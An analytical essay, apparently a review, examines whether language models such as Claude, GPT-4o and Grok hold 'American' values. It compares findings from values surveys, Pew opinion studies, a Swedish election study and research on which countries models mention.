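Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, a list of written principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Pourdavood argues that these principles explain why Claude's answers are more extreme than any country's on so many questions. One principle is to choose the "least discriminatory" response, which is at the end of a survey scale.

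Claude's position on the map fits this argument. It scores higher on self-expression than all 90 countries, but its secular score is moderate, and many of the principles in its constitution concern tolerance, equality and freedom. The constitution draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which isn't specifically American. Pourdavood suggests that the people who wrote the constitution share the Western liberal outlook of much of the training text, so the constitution and the training text reinforce each other.

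When Pourdavood removed the instruction to state a view, Claude still answered 33 questions, and those answers correlated at 0.98 with its original ones. The values therefore don't come from that instruction. But the test can't show which part of training they come from, because the pretraining, human feedback and constitution were all still in place.

The requests for advice have the same limit, because either fixed principles or any strong default could make Claude's advice this steady across countries. Telling Claude which country the user was writing from changed the position behind its advice in only 138 of 545 comparisons, and 60 percent of those changes were towards the country's actual values. Claude explicitly deferred to the user's culture or personal values in 3.5 percent of its replies.

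The main weakness of Pourdavood's study is that it didn't compare Claude with a model trained without a constitution. Pourdavood acknowledges this and says that similar results from such models would make the constitution a less likely cause. Other studies have already found similar results in other companies' models. GPT-4o landed beside Finland, and Qwen 3.6 Flash landed beyond Sweden. GPT-4o and Mistral-7B also rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, as Claude did.

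Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the second-lowest self-expression score of the ten models on Nguyen and Ahmad's map. If the constitution moved Claude further toward self-expression than other training methods moved other models, Claude's score should be among the highest. The test is imperfect because the researchers used a later version of Claude and told it to answer as a human being. Other companies also train on written rules. OpenAI, for example, used rule-based rewards for GPT-4.

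A fairer test would keep the model the same and change only the constitution. Anthropic researchers have already trained a model on principles drawn from about 1,000 Americans. Comparing its answers to the same 55 questions with the standard model's would show how much the principles matter, and whether principles chosen by Americans bring a model's answers closer to Americans' answers.

### Does the survey format create the lean?

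Nguyen and Ahmad think the Western lean may come more from the test than from the training data, because the test consists of ten questions in English. But Talkie also answered The Economist's survey and landed outside the self-expression half. If the questionnaire alone pushed models towards self-expression, it should have pushed Talkie there too.

Haslett and colleagues also gave their twenty models a second questionnaire, with 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. All twenty models' answers were again closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. Claude's advice to users leaned towards the same positions as its survey answers, but less strongly.

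The format can still affect a model's exact position. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, the tuned models answered the 40-item questionnaire both with fixed options and in free text. The two sets of results correlated at 0.98, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.54, so the format hardly mattered for one model but considerably changed the order of another's values.

The format may matter most for religion, where a model can look secular because it has no faith to report. Post-training could add to this effect. Pourdavood notes that Claude readily denies that men make better leaders but tends to decline to say whether it believes in God, which suggests that its training makes it less likely to claim a faith. No study here has tested this explanation.

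### What could push a model past the American average?

The American average lies between people who disagree, so a model can end up beyond it without any northern European influence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested one way this could happen. They took American poll questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then trained three base models on sets of answers with different shares from each group and measured

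agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2).

Suppose 70 percent of the training answers come from group 1, and the trained model matches group 1 on 90 questions and group 2 on the other 10. Training has then amplified a 70 percent majority to 90 percent. All three models amplified the majority on questions that the training covered when they answered directly. On other questions they moved in the same direction, but less. The amplification largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

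Training that increases the majority's share of answers could move a model past Sweden even if it learned only from American opinions. Suppose 70 percent of the training answers rate homosexuality 10 and 30 percent rate it 1, for an average of 7.3. If training raises the majority's share to 95 percent, the model's average becomes 9.55, which is higher than the 9.02 average of the most accepting country in Pourdavood's data.

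But amplification strengthens whichever view is in the majority. Americans are religious for a rich country, so amplifying a representative sample of American opinion should make a model more religious, not more secular. The training material must therefore already be more secular than average American opinion, and explanations for this are mostly conjecture.

One possibility is that educated and less religious people write a large share of the text on the web. Talkie shows that a model's values can depend on when its training text was written, but none of these studies compares models trained on text by more and less educated writers.

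Guidelines for raters and for the writers of example answers could have a similar effect if they reward tolerant or harmless replies. Haslett and colleagues found some indirect support for this in their moral questionnaire. Americans and the models both gave their highest ratings to statements about care, the concern closest to harmlessness, while Chinese respondents gave those statements average ratings. Without them, the models were still more similar to Americans than to Chinese respondents, but the difference shrank by about a third. The researchers doubt that harmlessness also explains the World Values Survey results.

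Rules against discrimination could explain extreme answers on homosexuality, immigrants and women's rights, but they don't explain secular answers about God well. None of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained with and without such rules, so this explanation is also conjecture.

Training on other models' outputs is the only one of these influences that researchers have tested directly. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models from three families on the outputs of models with a known political, educational or religious leaning. The smaller models picked up the leaning even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. This could help explain why Chinese and American models give similar answers. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of its GPT models, and there are anecdotal reports of DeepSeek identifying itself as GPT-4. It is unproven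 that commercial models inherited their values this way, and copying would not explain how the first models acquired theirs.

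## In what sense is the default American?

Calling a language model's default "American" can mean at least four things. It can mean that the model's answers resemble those of the average American, or those of some group of Americans, such as college-educated Democrats. It can also mean that American companies, raters and text produced the model. Finally, it can mean that the model defaults to American places and institutions, so that a user who mentions "the governor" gets an answer about a US state.

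Each of these can be true without the others. A model built in San Francisco could answer values surveys like the average Dane and still give prices in dollars by default.

### The average American

The country rankings place the average American anywhere from first to fourteenth in closeness to a model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tests the claim another way, by comparing models only with American adults. It uses 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. The nine models tested, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are all now outdated.

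The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer and compared these probabilities with the answers of the whole American sample and of 60 groups within it. Their score, which Liu and colleagues later applied to countries, is based on the Wasserstein distance and equals 1 for a perfect match.

All 60 groups matched the American public better than any of the models did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. This is strong evidence that those early models did not answer like a cross-section of Americans.

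It is weaker evidence that their opinions were unusual, because the score also penalises certainty. Suppose 60 percent of Americans agree with a statement. A model that always agrees scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while a group in which only 30 percent agree scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The group scores higher even though most of its members reject the majority view, which the model always gives. On most questions, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer.

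### Liberal and educated Americans

The same study is the best-known source for the idea that models resemble a particular kind of American. The table shows scores for three OpenAI models. The company trained Davinci only to predict text, but tuned the other two to follow instructions.

| American group | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
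| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

Davinci was closest to moderates and to people on low incomes. The tuned models were closest to liberals and to people on high incomes, and also matched educated and less religious people relatively well. They poorly matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

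Text-davinci-003 was further from liberals than davinci was, though, with similarity scores of 0.721 and 0.774 respectively. It came out as "liberal" because it had moved even further from everyone else. It was closer to liberals than to conservatives by only 0.038, which on a question with four options is about a ninth of the step between adjacent answers.

Santurkar and colleagues suspected that text-davinci-003 gave the most common liberal answer every time, so they also compared it with each group's answers after giving extra weight to the group's most common answer. By that comparison, the model came close to the typical views of liberals and moderates on contentious topics. For example, it assigned more than 99 percent probability to approving of Joe Biden, which exaggerates Democrats' typical view rather than representing the range of their views. It was also inconsistent across subjects.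 On religion, both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives, which fits neither a liberal American nor a northern European default.

Later tests used other methods but mostly agree on the direction. In its 2026 test, The Economist asked models questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of American voters, and used a method adapted from the political scientist Lee Drutman to place the models on an economic and a social axis. The blog Why Evolution Is True quotes its conclusion: "In American terms, ai models are Democrats." The blog's author reads The Economist's chart as showing every model far closer to 2020 Biden voters than to Trump voters. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model, and all the others favoured affirmative action for women and minorities.

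Grok was nearer the centre than the other models on economics but just as socially liberal. The blog's author places it lower than nearly all countries on the secular axis of the magazine's values map. Grok can therefore give answers close to Democrats' views on social policy and traditional answers about religion or authority, so a party label doesn't reliably predict a model's place on the map.

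The Washington Post found larger differences between companies, according to a Romanian account in Jurnalul, *ChatGPT are o orientare politică clară*. OpenAI's models most often gave answers close to Democratic positions, while Claude and Gemini gave arguments from several sides. How much a model resembles Democrats may therefore depend on whether the test makes it pick an answer.

None of these tests shows that the models resemble American liberals in particular. On a chart with only American voters, a typical Swede or Dutch person might well land among the Democrats too. Comparing a model with just the United States and China has the same problem.

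### When a group of Americans looks like another country

The Inglehart-Welzel map compares a model with national averages, so it is hard to tell whether the model resembles a country or a group within another country. If educated, secular Americans are near the Dutch average, a model that answers exactly as they do will appear closest to the Netherlands.

In this made-up example, the United States consists of two groups:

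| | Share of Americans | Self-expression | Secular | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | | 2.50 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Secular, educated Americans | 35% | 2.50 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Other Americans | 65% | 1.20 | −0.80 | 2.39 |
| United States, average | 100% | 1.66 | −0.10 | 1.55 |
| Netherlands, average | | 2.40 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The map would place this model with the Netherlands, although more than a third of Americans give the same answers. The model would answer like the average Dutch person and also like a secular, educated American.

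Population size also matters. Suppose 40 percent of Dutch people and 10 percent of Americans share the model's outlook. The Netherlands has about 18 million people and the United States about 340 million, so roughly 7 million Dutch people and 34 million Americans would hold it. Americans with that outlook would outnumber the Dutch by nearly five to one, even though it would be four times as common among the Dutch.

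Inglehart and Baker's survey work suggests that American Protestants and Catholics would sit fairly close together. The more relevant division here is between religious and secular Americans. Researchers also disagree about how much countries matter. As *People Are Not Just Their Countries* recounts, Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues defend the nation as a powerful cultural unit.

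A researcher could settle the point with the map's procedure by averaging the scores of American graduates who rarely attend church instead of those of all Americans. A fair comparison would do the same for Dutch and Swedish graduates, because comparing an American elite with the whole Dutch population would mix up the effects of education and country.

The European data suggest that country and personal characteristics both matter. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, country alone explained about as much of the variation in how well people matched the models as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Using both explained considerably more than using either alone. A model can therefore resemble educated people everywhere and still be closer to educated Swedes than to educated Bulgarians. The survey included no Americans, so it can't show whether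 the models are closer to educated Swedes or educated Americans.

### The middle of Swedish politics

If models are left of centre in the United States because their values are northern European, they should be near the centre in Sweden. A study of the September 2026 Swedish election seems to find that they are.

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write Swedish texts about 107 political issues, such as whether Sweden should adopt the euro. They combined each issue with 77 writing tasks, including essays, speeches and tweets. Some prompts named only the proposal, while others told the model to argue that it was a good or a bad idea. This produced 148,302 attempted responses, nearly all usable.

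Another model then classified each text on a five-step scale from entirely for to entirely against the proposal, which the researchers converted to numbers from +2 to −2. The planned check by human coders is not yet complete. For 97 of the issues, Swedish voting advice websites list the positions of all eight parliamentary parties as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The table gives the average gap between the models' neutrally prompted texts and four of the parties, ordered from left to right:

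| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The centre-left Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, are the closest party to all six models, though Grok is almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release about the study, treats Grok as the exception because of its texts on migration, crime and gender.

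Bruinsma and colleagues contrast their Swedish result with an American study in which every model leaned towards the Democrats, and note that Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on issues such as tax and welfare. The two results are compatible, but the Swedish result would look much the same if the models had no political position.

A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every issue. The parties can't score 0, so this model would be between 1 and 2 points from each of them, and closest to the party with the mildest positions. All 48 distances in the study lie between 1.45 and 1.92. GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 issues, so a good part of its place in the "middle" could come from texts that take no side. Comparing the real models' distances from each party with those of an all-zero model would help test this.

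The models also tended to support whatever proposal they were asked to write about. No model mostly opposed a neutrally worded proposal on any of the 107 issues. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the first proposal extends legal recognition and the second removes an existing reform. They averaged +0.63 on allowing prison sentences for children.

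Such scores measure which arguments a model produces on request. Someone who asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro is partly asking for a case in favour, so the essay reveals little about which answer the model would choose itself. In a values survey, the model has to choose its own answer, and there Claude rejected the death penalty as firmly as the scale allows.

The study also uses parties for comparison, and their positions may differ from those of their voters. Most of the issues are practical ones, such as fuel tax and dental care, and no American respondents or parties answered the same questions. The study therefore gives the Nordic reading little direct support. It is more useful for showing that a label such as "left-wing" depends on the country, since a model that seems partisan compared with American voters may not favour any party in Sweden.

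### American companies, raters and text

Unlike models from Mistral and DeepSeek, those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American in origin. "American" is a less accurate description of the people who trained them. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpenAI's early raters as mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. That description doesn't give the raters' nationality, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI may have used other people for its production systems.

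A model's origin seems to matter most on questions about states and their leaders. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate democratic and authoritarian countries and their leaders, and found that the models' national biases differed by company and country. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* that reached a similar conclusion. In The Economist's test, the Chinese model strongly disagreed that Taiwan is an independent country.

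A company's nationality can help predict what its model writes about Taiwan, but it is a poor guide to the model's answers on personal morality, such as questions about divorce. On moral questions, the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested leaned towards American answers almost as strongly as the American models did.

### Which countries models mention

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, tested which places models choose as examples. They wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life. They didn't specify a place in the questions and told the model to choose one. Eight models answered in 24 languages. Another model then identified the places in each answer and was right in 98 percent of the 264 cases checked.

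The models most often chose a country where the language of the question is official. Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, did so in 43 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 78 percent. The researchers excluded these answers to see which countries the models chose when the language didn't account for the choice. Japan led for five models and the United States for two, with a tie for Gemini. The published counts for all eight models add up to 13,261 mentions of Japan and 9,518 of the United States.

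This comparison puts the United States at a disadvantage because it doesn't count mentions of the country in answers to English questions. But that can't explain Japan's lead. Roughly 3,300 of the 10,560 answers to English questions, or about 31 percent, were about countries where English is official. Even if all of those had been about the United States, its total would rise to only about 12,800, still below Japan's, which likewise leaves out answers to Japanese questions.

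The United States still comes up far more often than most countries, including in languages with few ties to it. It came up more often than Japan on the topics of geography and the economy. Tuned models also concentrated on both countries much more than base models did.

Language models may mention Japan so often because many writers treat it as a standard example of a distinctive culture, so the mentions do not show that the models have Japanese values. Similarly, a model can use the United States as an example for reasons unrelated to how it answers questions about God or abortion.

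The test also requires the model to name a place, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model assumes an American setting when none is given. A closer test would ask everyday questions in English without mentioning a country, such as how old one must be to buy alcohol or which number to call in an emergency, and count how often the model gave the American answer without saying that it was American. The closest finding in the values research is the "American accent" that Johnson and colleagues described in GPT-3's summaries of foreign texts.

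### What other labels get right and wrong

Other labels avoid some of the problems with "American". "WEIRD", a term from psychology, stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The table compares five labels with results from the values research:

| Label | What it predicts correctly | What it gets wrong or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American | GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's answers about work; the weight PaLM put on freedom over security | The nearest countries to OpenAI's models and Claude on the map |
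| Western | Claude's answers being much closer to Germany's than to Libya's | Which Western country is closest |
| Northern European | GPT-4o landing beside Finland; Sweden's first place among European countries | Grok's traditional answers; PaLM's match with Americans on belief in hell |
| WEIRD | Better matches with rich countries and with educated people | The difference between Sweden and the United States, since both qualify |
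| Educated liberal | Closeness to Democratic voters and distance from the average American | Sweden's lead over Bulgaria, which remained after reweighting for education and income |

"Western" is the safest of these labels and the least informative. It also needs a date, because Western opinion from before 1931, the period Talkie's training texts come from, would be a poor guide to today's models.

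"Northern European" is the most precise label for the models' position on the map, but readers may take it to mean that Nordic text or Nordic raters shaped the models, and there is no evidence of that. The label also understates how extreme some answers are, because many of Claude's answers in Pourdavood's survey lay beyond every country's average.

"Educated liberal" explains two results, since someone with those views would be far from the American average and could be near the Dutch one. But "liberal" refers to the left in the United States, while Sweden's Liberals are a centre-right party that favours a market economy. All six models were further from that party than from the Social Democrats.

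The best argument for keeping "American" is that the models may combine opinions the way Americans do, even when each opinion is more common in Sweden. The models that The Economist tested combined support for affirmative action with other positions that place a person among American Democrats. If educated Americans wrote much of the models' English text, the population arithmetic above makes them a more likely source of these opinions than the far fewer Dutch or Swedish people with similar views. On this reading, the models' average answers match Finland's by coincidence, and "American" correctly describes where the opinions came from.

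That argument is plausible, but closeness to Democrats alone doesn't establish it, since northern Europeans might give similar answers to Democrats. Researchers would need questions on which American liberals and northern Europeans clearly disagree. The choice between freedom and security might be one, because Americans as a whole chose freedom much more often than Australians did. If current models sided with American liberals on most such questions, "American" would accurately describe even a model whose nearest country is Denmark.
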